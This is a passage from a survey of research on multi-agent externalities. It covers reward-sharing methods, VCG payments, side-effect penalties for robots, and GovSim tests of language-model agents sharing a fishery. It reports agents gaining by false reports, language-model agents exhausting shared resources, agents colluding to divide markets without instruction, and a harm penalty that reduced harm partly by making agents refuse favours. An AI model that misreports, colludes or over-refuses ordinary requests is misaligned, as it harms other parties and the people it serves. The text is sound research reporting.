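Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in four games: the repeated dilemma, Harvest with twelve agents, and two- and four-agent versions of a coin game, in which taking another agent's coin earns a reward of 1 but reduces that agent's reward by 2. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative in the coin games and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead. They then changed the reward scale during training in four ways, including a steady rise to five times the original size and a decay to about 2% of it. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief drops when one of the changes brought the rewards close to zero.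 MATE lost much of its cooperation in nearly all cases and sometimes did worse than agents without payments. LIO did about as well as before in the four-agent coin game but much worse in the other games.

An agent using DRIVE needs to know its neighbours' rewards but not their parameters, and it has to trust what they report. In the two-player game, a defector ends up with the average reward its neighbour reports, so a neighbour that reported −30 instead of −3 could leave the defector with −30. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could undermine cooperation.

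### Payments that make honest reports pay

The same weakness affected the radio links that overstated their prices and the firm that feigned reluctance to sell. In each case an agent could gain because its report directly set an amount that others paid or lost. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this link. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to learning agents. Each agent i reports a value vᵢ(a) for every possible joint action a. The mechanism picks the action a\* with the highest total and charges agent i

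pᵢ = max Σ vⱼ(b) − Σ vⱼ(a\*)

Both sums leave out agent i, and the maximum is over all joint actions b. The payment is therefore the most the others could have received in total if agent i's preferences were ignored, minus the total they actually receive.

In the river example, the mechanism picks 6 units. Firm 2 would have had 50 without firm 1 but now has 26, so firm 1 pays 24, the same as under Pigou's tax. Firm 1 would have had 50 without firm 2 but now has 42, so firm 2 pays 8, which is also the smallest sum for which firm 1 would have agreed to cut its output. The rule therefore accounts for Coase's point that restraining A harms A. After these payments, each firm has 18, and the mechanism has collected the remaining 32.

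If firm 1 is honest, firm 2 ends up with the true total minus 50 after its payment. The 50 depends only on firm 1's report, so firm 2 can gain only by raising the total, and an honest report already leads the mechanism to the highest possible total. If firm 2 claimed to lose 8 per unit instead of 4, the mechanism would pick 2 units. Firm 2 would then have 42 before paying 32, which would leave it with 10. If it claimed to lose nothing, the mechanism would pick 10 units, and firm 2 would pay nothing and again be left with 10.

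The payments can also be awkward when a seller values its own good more than the buyer does. Ng and colleagues point out that, under the standard rule, the seller has to pay the buyer's valuation just to keep what it already owns. Both remedies they offer require the mechanism to subsidise the trade.

In a game that lasts many steps, an agent's report has to include its expected future rewards and payments, and all agents have to calculate these in the same way. Ng and colleagues imagine two agents at the entrance to a treasure tunnel with room for only one of them. The first agent values the treasure at 100 and the second at 90. If both report these values, the first goes in and pays 90, for a net gain of 10. But if the first subtracts its expected payment and reports 10 while the second still reports 90, the second gets the treasure even though it values it less. The incentive to be honest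 is also weaker over many steps, because honesty is an agent's best choice only if the others are honest too.

The main obstacle is computation. Five agents with eight actions each, as in a small version of Cleanup, have 8⁵ = 32,768 possible joint actions. At every step, each agent would have to report a value for every joint action, and the mechanism would have to search the list six times, once to choose the action and once for each agent's payment. With twelve agents, the list has about 69 billion entries. Calculating the values is harder still, because each depends on everything that might happen afterwards. With five agents, planning two steps ahead means comparing over a billion sequences of joint actions, even without counting random outcomes.

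Ng and colleagues first define the correct reports for agents that know exactly how their environment works, then consider agents that must learn approximations from experience. The reports also depend on how far ahead each agent looks. If the treasure is 100 steps away and an agent looks only 50 steps ahead, it will value the tunnel at zero. In Harvest, agents with that horizon would report no loss from apples that fail to grow 300 steps later, and the mechanism would charge nothing for picking a patch bare.

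## Robots penalised for side effects they cause together

A mechanism that relies on reported values protects only those who can report them. The student who will use a shared kitchen after a robot, or the worker who needs to get through a warehouse corridor, may not be there when the robot plans. The designer can still account for their losses by including an estimate of those losses in the robot's objective.

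### Leaving a place usable for others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, do this for a single learner. The other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the learner has finished. Until then the learner receives its ordinary reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. On reaching its final state s′ it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F(s′) estimates how well the others can do from there and α₂ is the weight on their results. The learner may not know who comes next or what they want. It therefore works with a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V), where V(s′) is the reward that one possible successor could expect from s′. The paper offers three definitions of F:

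- The average is Σ P(V) · V(s′).
- The worst case is the lowest V(s′) on the list.
- The third definition, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), compares the final state with the initial state s₀ and gives no credit for improvements.

One of the paper's grid worlds has six agents who enter through different doors and all want to play with the same doll. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the first agent decides where to leave the doll. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four successors are equally likely. If the first agent leaves the doll in its original place, three of them need 7 steps and the fourth needs 9. If it leaves the doll near those three, they need 4 steps each but the fourth needs 12. If it leaves the doll in the middle, all four need 8.

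| Where the learner leaves the doll | Average | Worst case | Average without credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the first three | −6 | −12 | −8.25 |
| In the middle | −8 | −8 | −8.25 |
| In its original place | −7.5 | −9 | −7.5 |

If the learner itself does equally well under all three options, each definition leads it to a different choice. The average favours the majority, the worst case favours the middle, and the third definition favours leaving the doll alone, because moving it would make somebody worse off. The learner in the paper made these three choices.

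The estimate also has to reflect what the others can do. In a simulated kitchen, cooking left traces of peanut, and the next cook was allergic. A comparison method assumed the next cook would have the same abilities as the learner, and it used one step for cleaning, which was not enough. The considerate learner used two steps for disinfecting, and the next cook could prepare a meal. In this test the learner knew the next cook's value function exactly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that their method could fail to help others, or even harm them, if the list of value functions is inaccurate.

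Because the extra term is added only at the end, a learner that expects a large penalty may also put off finishing. The paper proves that this can't be the best policy if every step has a negative reward, the learner can always finish, and future rewards count in full. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to some effects on what others know or believe. For example, a robot that moves a key may leave it within easy reach of people who no longer know where to look.

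In a preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also let a second agent act at the same time as the learner. Both agents needed the only key to a factory. A selfish learner left with the key, and the agents' rewards totalled −147. When the learner gave a small weight to the other agent's reward, it took one extra step to return the key, and the total rose to −58. But the second agent followed a fixed rule, so only the learner adapted.

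### Dividing a joint penalty

One robot moving a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor may bother nobody, but several doing so at once block the corridor for the people who work there. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) study this kind of harm in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*. They assume that no robot affects another's task, so each can plan its own work well without considering the others, but a plan made this way doesn't account for the blockage.

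A central program therefore checks the plans. One part of it, the monitor, estimates the side effects of all the plans together and expresses them as a joint penalty. Another part, the blame resolver, divides this penalty among the robots. The method, RECON, has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task.
2. The monitor calculates the joint penalty for the combined plans.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the blame resolver assigns each robot a share.
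4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first objective and a low share of the penalty as the second.

RECON compares the current situation with its counterfactual neighbours, whereas a difference reward would remove a robot. Counterfactual neighbours are states that differ from the current one only in features that the robots can change and that determine the side effect, such as the size of the shelves they carry. Everything else, including the robots' positions, stays the same. For each robot, the resolver uses only the neighbours that can occur and that this robot could bring about by itself. It might compare a robot carrying a large shelf with the same robot carrying a small one.

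Let R(s) be the joint penalty in state s, and R\* the highest joint penalty possible in any state. Robot i's share Bᵢ is

bᵢ = ½ · [R\* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

Bᵢ = R(s) · bᵢ / Σ bⱼ

The minimum runs over robot i's counterfactual neighbours s′, and the sum in the second line runs over all robots. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The difference R(s) − min R(s′) is the reduction in R robot i could have achieved alone.

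Suppose the joint penalty is 10, which is also the maximum. Robot 1 could have reduced it to 4, and robot 2 could not have reduced it. Ignoring ε, b₁ is ½ · (10 + 6) = 8 and b₂ is ½ · (10 + 0) = 5. The formula assigns about 6.2 of the penalty to robot 1 (10 × 8/13) and about 3.8 to robot 2 (10 × 5/13). The reductions each robot could have made are 6 and 0.

### Should the second robot pay?

Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe the blame as proportional to a robot's ability to reduce the harm, but robot 2 has no such ability and still receives a penalty of 3.8. This happens because R\* gives every robot the same base amount, so no robot's penalty can be more than about twice another's. If the joint penalty were only 2 and robot 1 could have removed all of it, the shares would be 1.09 and 0.91, which are almost equal.

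The base amount is useful when each of several robots would have caused the harm on its own. If either of two large shelves is enough to block a corridor, neither robot can reduce the penalty alone, so both plain reductions are zero. Difference rewards have the same problem when two firefighters soak the same patch of ground. RECON gives each robot half of the penalty, so both have a reason to look for another route.

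Robot 2 may also have more options than it seems to. Counterfactual neighbours keep its position fixed, so they show only that a different load would not have helped. When the robot plans again, it may find a free corridor, and the penalty gives it a reason to look for one.

But the charge also weakens robot 1's incentive. Suppose robot 1 makes the change and neither robot can reduce the remaining penalty of 4. Each is then charged 2. Robot 1's charge has fallen by only 4.2 although the harm has fallen by 6, and robot 2's has fallen by 1.8 although it did nothing. If robot 2 has no way to reduce the harm, any detour it makes to avoid its charge is wasted.

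A fairer division would depend on whether robot 2 could have helped once robot 1 had acted, which the formula leaves out. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, accounts for this by averaging what each robot adds over every order in which they might act. If the two robots together could have removed the whole penalty, robot 1 would add 6 when it goes first and 10 when it goes second, for an average of 8. Robot 2 would add 0 or 4, for an average of 2. If robot 2 could not have helped even after robot 1 had acted, the shares would be 6 and 0.

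*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility in systems where outcomes depend partly on chance. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject the Shapley value because it takes too much computation. Calculating it for 25 robots means considering about 34 million groups.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve several AI agents, compares the harm that removing all the agents would prevent with the harm that removing them one at a time would prevent. It warns against treating this comparison as a division of the harm among individuals. In the example, the robots could have removed 6 of the 10 by acting alone, and the other 4 cannot be attributed to either one in particular. RECON has to assign that 4 to the robots somehow. Robot 2's charge is defensible as a signal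 to look for alternatives, but it is a poor measure of fault.

### The task first, within a slack

In step 4, each robot has two objectives in a strict order. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. Taken literally, it would let a robot avoid harm only when two plans were exactly equally good for its task. A slack δ relaxes this by setting how much of its expected task reward the robot may give up. In state s, the robot may take any action a for which

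max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · δ

Here Q₁ is the long-run task reward and γ is the discount factor. The robot chooses the permitted action with the lowest expected penalty.

Suppose δ is 10 and γ is 0.95, so the robot may give up δ(1 − γ) = 0.5 in any one step. The direct route through the corridor is worth 100, a detour 99.7 and waiting 98. The robot may take the detour, which gives up 0.3, but may not wait, which gives up 2, even if waiting would prevent more harm. The factor (1 − γ) limits the total loss to δ, since a robot that gave up 0.5 at every step would lose 0.5/0.05 = 10 in total. A robot that deviates only a few times loses much less than its slack allows.

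With this ordering, the designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds of delay a blocked corridor is worth, as they would with a numerical weight. The exact size of the charges also matters less. Robot 1 will make its change whether that saves 4.2 or 6, provided the change is within its slack and no other permitted plan has a lower charge.

The drawback is that the robots can't exceed the slack, however much harm that would prevent. That may be acceptable when the harm is a briefly blocked corridor, but not when a robot might injure somebody. Rustagi and Saisubramanian limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but don't hinder the robots' tasks.

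### Simulations and a trial with two robots

The simulations covered warehouse robots, kitchen robots that had to keep food away from garbage bins, and underwater robots that carried chemical samples past coral. Each setting had five layouts. In tests with 25 robots, having only the robots with the most blame replan was enough to reduce the harm considerably. Rustagi and Saisubramanian then let half of the robots replan and compared RECON with a difference reward and a considerate reward. RECON had the lowest penalties in all three settings. Some harm could remain even when every robot replanned, because in some tasks every best route caused some harm.

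The physical trial used two TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots, which made deliveries around an indoor course. The course had marked spots where a robot incurred a penalty, and its layout made it impossible to avoid all of them. The last column gives planning times from the warehouse simulation:

| Method | Harmful states in the robot trial | Planning time for 100 simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
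| Task only | 40.3% | – |
| Difference reward | 38.9% | 10.0 minutes |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% | 9.1 minutes |
| RECON, extended version | 10.3% | 19.0 minutes |

The extended version also predicts penalties for situations that did not occur under the original plans. It cut the share of harmful states by about three quarters. This change was much larger than the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was 4.8 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the method.

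But the two alternatives were weaker than their names suggest. The difference reward compared each state with the most harmful one the robot could have brought about, instead of the one that would have resulted without the robot. The considerate reward used the blame assigned to the other robots in place of the robot's own. In the example with a penalty of 10, the robot that could have helped would receive 3.8 and the one that could not would receive 6.2. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the considerate reward's poor result to the smaller joint penalties with only two robots, which made each robot less cautious. Swapping the blame may also have contributed. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method in *Be Considerate*, where the learner estimates what others will be able to do later.

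The tests also don't isolate harm that arises only when robots act together. In the simulations, the penalty for N robots with the same harmful feature was

β · log(α · N + 1)

where β scales the penalty and α sets how quickly it rises. With both set to 1, one robot causes a penalty of 0.69, two cause 1.10, ten cause 2.40 and eleven cause 2.48. The first robot adds the most, and two robots never do more than twice the harm of one. In the physical trial, too, a single robot on a marked spot was enough for a penalty. The results are therefore better evidence that RECON can divide a shared penalty than that it can deal with robots that are harmless until they meet.

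This penalty also suits the way RECON divides blame. With eleven robots in a corridor, any one of them could reduce the penalty by only 0.09 by leaving, although the average share of the total is 0.23. If each robot were penalised only for the amount it could remove, none of the eleven would have much reason to leave.

### The cost to the task

Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't report how much task performance the robots gave up, but Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) do for a closely related method in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*. They simulated robots pushing boxes across floors that make a loud noise when neighbouring robots push at the same time. A robot pushing alone incurs no penalty, so the harm arises only when robots act together.

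In Choudhury and colleagues' method, each robot discards the actions that would exceed its slack, and neighbouring robots then choose the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected joint penalty, without assigning blame. The researchers compared this method with one in which robots learned separately and split each joint penalty equally.

With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, and the robots gave up an average of 2.6% of their task value. The equal split removed about 50%, and the robots gave up 9.5%. With seven robots on larger maps, coordination removed 90% of the side effects, but the average loss of task value rose to 36%, and one robot gave up 45%. Under the equal split, the seven robots gave up an average of 46%.

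A task-first ordering therefore doesn't guarantee that the robots lose little task value. In these comparisons the slack was 100%, so the ordering put little limit on what they could give up. A designer who wants to protect the task has to choose a smaller slack and accept more harm. In a second simulation, five painting robots had to avoid crowding into narrow corridors. They gave up less than 5% of their task value even when the slack allowed much more, partly because the limit on each step is strict.

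The comparison also shows that an equal split can be both less effective and less efficient, which matters for RECON because its shares are nearly equal when the harm is small. But the coordinated robots differed from the others both in how they handled the penalty and in how they chose their actions, so the results don't show what a better division of blame would achieve alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also say that coordination is hard to extend to large groups, whereas RECON planned for 100 robots in minutes in two of its three settings and in about three and a half hours in the kitchen.

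### Where the monitor's knowledge comes from

RECON's robots start with no knowledge of the side effects, but the monitor needs a model of the side effects and their severity. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the monitor gets this model from a designer or from human feedback. The first option is doubtful, because the designer would need to foresee the harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable for systems that work outside controlled settings.

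*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) examines how a single agent can learn the penalty for side effects after deployment, either from people's reactions or through its own exploration. Choudhury and colleagues extend learning from people's reactions to groups of agents. A person approves or rejects joint actions, and a classifier learns to predict the person's decision on joint actions they have not seen.

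With the box-pushing robots, examples from randomly chosen situations worked about as well as perfect knowledge of the penalty. Examples from the robots' usual routes gave less reliable results because they showed little of what would happen if the robots behaved differently. With the painting robots, both kinds of example eventually halved the side effects. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, and a real person would also have to recognise the harm. For example, a warehouse worker will notice a blocked corridor but may overlook shelves that block a fire exit.

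### Harm that moves when the plans change

RECON calculates its charges from the robots' original plans. If all the robots avoid corridor A because of a charge there, they may meet in corridor B, which has no charge because it was empty in those plans. The same thing happened to the two agents that kept overshooting because each responded to what the other had just done.

One remedy would be to run RECON again after every change of plan, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider this too computationally demanding. Their extended version learns to predict a robot's penalty from a few features. In the warehouse, these are the size of the shelf, its stage of processing and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor. Because the features don't include location, a penalty learned in corridor A also applies in corridor B. The training data can include the counterfactual neighbours as well as the original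 states, but the extension reduced harm considerably in the simulations even without the neighbours.

The prediction can only be as good as the chosen features. A robot can't predict from shelf size or corridor width that the new routes will wake people who live beside the loading dock. It also can't tell from these features how many other robots have switched to the same corridor, so it may avoid an empty one or enter a crowded one.

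Later work by the same group keeps the strict order of objectives. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) applies it to finding routes for many agents at once. In a summary of his doctoral research, *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi (2025) names changing environments and agents that see only part of their surroundings as problems for future work.

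Researchers have also penalised agents built on language models for side effects. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for them fell by 7 percentage points.

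The researchers also tried an automatic check that reports downstream errors. One version lists every file edited in the last round if anything has gone wrong. Another uses counterfactual comparisons to identify the exact code that broke the tests, much as RECON is used to find the robot that could have prevented the harm. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents find safer ways to grant a favour, whereas the penalty worked partly by making them refuse.

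## Language-model agents sharing a fishery

An agent built on a large language model can change its behaviour during a task, even though its trained parameters stay fixed, because its context changes. The context is the text the model receives before each decision, and it usually includes the agent's instructions, the current situation and notes on what happened earlier. If a new note records that the group agreed to catch less, the agent's next decision may be different.

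A language-model agent can respond to a single complaint, or to a warning about harm that hasn't happened yet, whereas a Q-learning agent has to receive a neighbour's loss as part of its numerical reward many times before it changes its habits. But the language-model agent keeps the lesson only as long as the text stays in its memory. The next run starts with the same parameters and an empty memory, so agents that ruined a shared resource once will probably do so again.

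### Five fishermen and a lake

To test whether such agents can share a resource, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it hands them out at random.
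2. A mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
3. Each agent writes down what it needs to remember, and the program adds this to its notes.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own long-run income and earns $1,000 per ton caught. Two other games use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds who share a pasture and one with factory owners who share a river, where each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water.

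With a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If one agent takes 30 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the remaining 30 tons grow to 60. For the lake to refill, the group can take only 10 tons in the second month, or 2 each.

| Catch over two months (tons) | Overfisher | Each of the others | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
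| Everyone takes 10 both times | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| One takes 30, then all take 2 | 32 | 12 | 80 |

The overfisher gains 12 tons and imposes an externality on the other four, who lose 32 tons between them. If everyone instead took 10 tons again in the second month, only 10 tons would remain in the lake. The stock would then grow to 20 tons, and the third month's catch would empty the lake.

Survival time is the number of months the stock lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. GovSim also measures each agent's total catch, the group's catch as a share of the sustainable maximum of 600 tons, how equally the agents divide the catch, and how often they take more than the sustainable limit.

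### Which groups survived in 2024

Only five of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested ever kept a resource alive for 12 months. These are the numbers of surviving runs out of five:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month. They had no chance to learn from the harm, because the first discussion comes after the first harvest. The results also differ strikingly between columns, even though the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

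In a further test, the researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, and overuse rose by about 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. Models asked to choose a catch without any group interaction did much worse, and even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

### Stating the harm in one sentence

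People sometimes judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it, which philosophers call universalization. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. When the resource is full, that amount is 10 per agent.

The sentence describes the externality but doesn't penalize it, so an agent that overfishes still keeps everything it catches. Even so, average survival time rose by 4 months and the average catch per agent by 29 tons, excluding two cases that had already lasted all 12 months. Claude-3 Haiku's survival time in the fishery rose from one month to 12. Llama-3-70B made the same gain in both the fishery and the pollution game, but it still stripped the pasture in the first month. Agents receive the sentence before their first harvest,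 whereas complaints from neighbours come later.

But the sentence also tells the agents the safe catch. Without it, GPT-4o survived every fishery run but caught an average of only 71 tons out of a possible 120. With it, GPT-4o caught 117. Some of this improvement probably came from the number, because knowing the safe limit gives an agent a reason to fish more, while a reminder that overfishing hurts others does not. Testing the number and the "if everyone" wording separately would show how much each contributes.

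The sentence also leaves out the size of the harm. In the two-month example, each extra ton caught left the group with two fewer tons the next month. An agent that knows only the limit can obey or ignore it, but can't compare that loss with its own gain.

### Newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with a few runs per setting. DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish from running out for 12 months with or without the sentence. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, and took exactly the sustainable maximum when the sentence was included. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reuses GovSim but leaves out both the discussion and the sentence, so the agents must coordinate using only the stock level and past harvests.

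*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a harsher version. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings leaves the game for good. A full lake could supply 50 tons a round and five agents need 35, but groups drawn from eight models reached round 12 without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 failed in opposite ways. Haiku overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral never overfished, but an average of 3.4 of its five agents starved because they caught too little. More caution would have helped Haiku and harmed Mistral. The starvation rule makes the percentages hard to compare with those from 2024, but clearly not all newer models manage a resource well.

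Scarcity made the results worse. When the lake's capacity shrank to 65 tons, the total supply over the 12 rounds was still enough for five agents if they saved the early surplus, but only 5% of groups avoided starvation.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a shared energy reserve. Four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, each had to maintain their own electricity supply without communicating. All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed the most it could regain in a round. When demand was a fifth higher, they drew it down below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The researchers calculated that even users who cared only about their own supply would have preserved the reserve if they had given later rounds enough weight, so these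 agents were harming themselves as well as their neighbours.

### A greedy member

Piatti and colleagues also let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months before adding a newcomer instructed to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate across the three games fell from 53% to 33%, and the average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

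Curvo and colleagues instead mixed different models in one group, without telling any agent to be greedy. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run, while groups of three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived one run in three. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake was usually empty after the first month. GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after the others objected, but the first harvest had often already done too much damage. The outcome also depended on the other model in the group, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

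### Laws, punishment and leaders

GovSim's agents can complain about another agent that overfishes, but they cannot fine it. Rehm lets them write laws as short programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, for example, and by default the game confiscates whatever an agent takes above the limit.

With the lake at full capacity, such laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%. The number of these runs rose from zero to four out of five for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4. The overall gain is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. The laws may also work without teaching the agents anything about harm, because the program enforces the limits even on an agent that would otherwise overfish.

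Punishment by other agents looks less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pot and can then pay to punish one another. In the original experiment with people, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. With language-model agents of several sizes, the option lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, so punishment was a misleading sign that an agent had harmed the others.

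Groups may do better with elected leaders. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that voted for a leader's policy had higher welfare and survival than groups with fixed leaders or none. In GovSim, every agent's catch is public, so an agent could become known for restraint, but the test without discussion doesn't show how much this publicity matters.

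### The same game in different words

If agents learn from text, changing the text may change what they learn. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but described it as a shared house whose residents have to remove the rubbish that piles up. Nearly every model lasted the full 12 months, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, which had quickly emptied the lake. The agents also began to discuss taking turns at the chore. Translating the fishery scenario into Japanese hardly affected survival, though DeepSeek-V3's average catch fell from 119 tons to 86.

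Rehm tested how single sentences affected agents' votes on a law that would permanently remove one named agent from the fishery. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

Agents' support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when they read on the ballot that the removed agent would not survive. It fell by 28 points when they read that removal required evidence and a prior warning, which the law did not provide. Agents reported ethical concerns on more than 90% of ballots whatever the wording, so they could recognise a harm without voting against it.

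Some tendencies are more stable. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that the division between selfish and altruistic models held across all its prompt variations in another social dilemma. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that changing how the agents' personas are represented caused large shifts in several settings, while other changes had smaller or more selective effects. A result from one version of GovSim therefore needs testing with other wordings before it can count as a property of the model.

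### From fish to computing capacity and markets

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a realistic counterpart to the lake, in which an organisation's agents share a pool of credits for calling outside software. GovSim and the energy experiment show that agents can exhaust such a pool while each follows its own instructions, and that testing one agent alone could miss this. They also suggest testing the agents when capacity is scarce, since a group may fail then even if it copes when capacity is plentiful.

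These simulations can't show how often this would happen in practice. GovSim gives its agents information about how the resource grows, how much is left and what everyone took, while an agent on a shared computing system may have no information about who else is using it. The members of a real system may also have unequal rights, which *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) models by letting one agent take everything left in the pool.

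The credits also differ from fish because the pool resets every day, however much the agents used. An agent that takes too much today leaves less for the others but finds a full pool tomorrow. It therefore has less selfish reason to hold back than a fisherman, whose overfishing shrinks his own future catch. The warning would have to describe the work that others can't finish today, because a sentence about next month's stock would be wrong.

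A market resembles the lake even less, because in GovSim a ton of fish earns $1,000 however much the agents catch, so no agent's decision affects the price. If the agents were competing sellers, the same kind of conversation that preserves the fish could create a cartel that limits output and raises prices for buyers, who would not be part of the conversation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents colluded or divided up markets without instructions to do so.

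## How much weight a neighbour's loss should get

Each language-model agent got the safe catch from the sentence about overfishing, but it still decided how much the others' loss should count. A learner with a numerical reward needs a numerical weight, w, for this. It multiplies a neighbour's gain or loss by w and adds the result to its direct reward. Chu and colleagues made w shrink with distance, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian largely avoided choosing a weight by putting each robot's task first.

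On the river, where each unit from firm 1 costs firm 2 an amount of 4, the best weight is easy to find as long as firm 1 knows the 4. Firm 1 treats 4w as an extra cost of every unit, so it makes 10 − 4w units:

| Weight w | Units firm 1 makes | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 66 |
| 1 | 6 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 66 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 |

A weight of 0.5 recovers 6 of the 8 lost to selfish learning, because the first cuts in output cost firm 1 very little. At a weight of 2, firm 1 cuts output too far, and the total is as low as if it had ignored the harm.

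### When the estimate of the harm is noisy

In practice firm 1 would have only an estimate of the harm. The following calculation is an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose the estimate is 4 + e, where the error e averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. Firm 1 then makes 10 − w(4 + e) units, which differs from the best level of 6 by 4(1 − w) − we. Total welfare falls by half the square of that difference, so the expected loss is

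½ · [(1 − w)² · 16 + w² · s²]

The first term is the cost of counting too little of the harm, and the second is the cost of reacting to errors. Raising w shrinks the first and increases the second. The sum is lowest where its slope, −16(1 − w) + w · s², is zero, which gives

w = 16 / (16 + s²)

| Standard deviation s | Best weight | Expected loss at the best weight | Expected loss at a weight of 1 |
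|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 32 |

With s = 4, a firm that takes every estimate at face value loses 8 on average, as much as if it ignored the harm. Halving the weight halves the loss. (The formula lets output fall below zero. If it can't, and the errors follow a bell curve, the last two losses in the right-hand column are about 7 and 22.)

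Firm 1 gives the estimated harm a weight of 0.5 because the estimate is uncertain, not because it considers firm 2's profit worth half as much as its own. If it learned the exact harm, it would count all of it. Averaging 16 independent estimates reduces the standard deviation from 4 to 1, which raises the best weight to 0.94. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same every time, such as that of a sensor that always reads too high.

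### Shrinking towards the usual harm

The 16 in the formula is the square of the true harm, which firm 1 doesn't know. It can only use what it knows about harms of this kind. Suppose that upstream firms like it do damage of 4 per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between firms, and that its own estimate again has errors with a standard deviation of 4. The best guess then starts from the average and moves part of the way towards the estimate:

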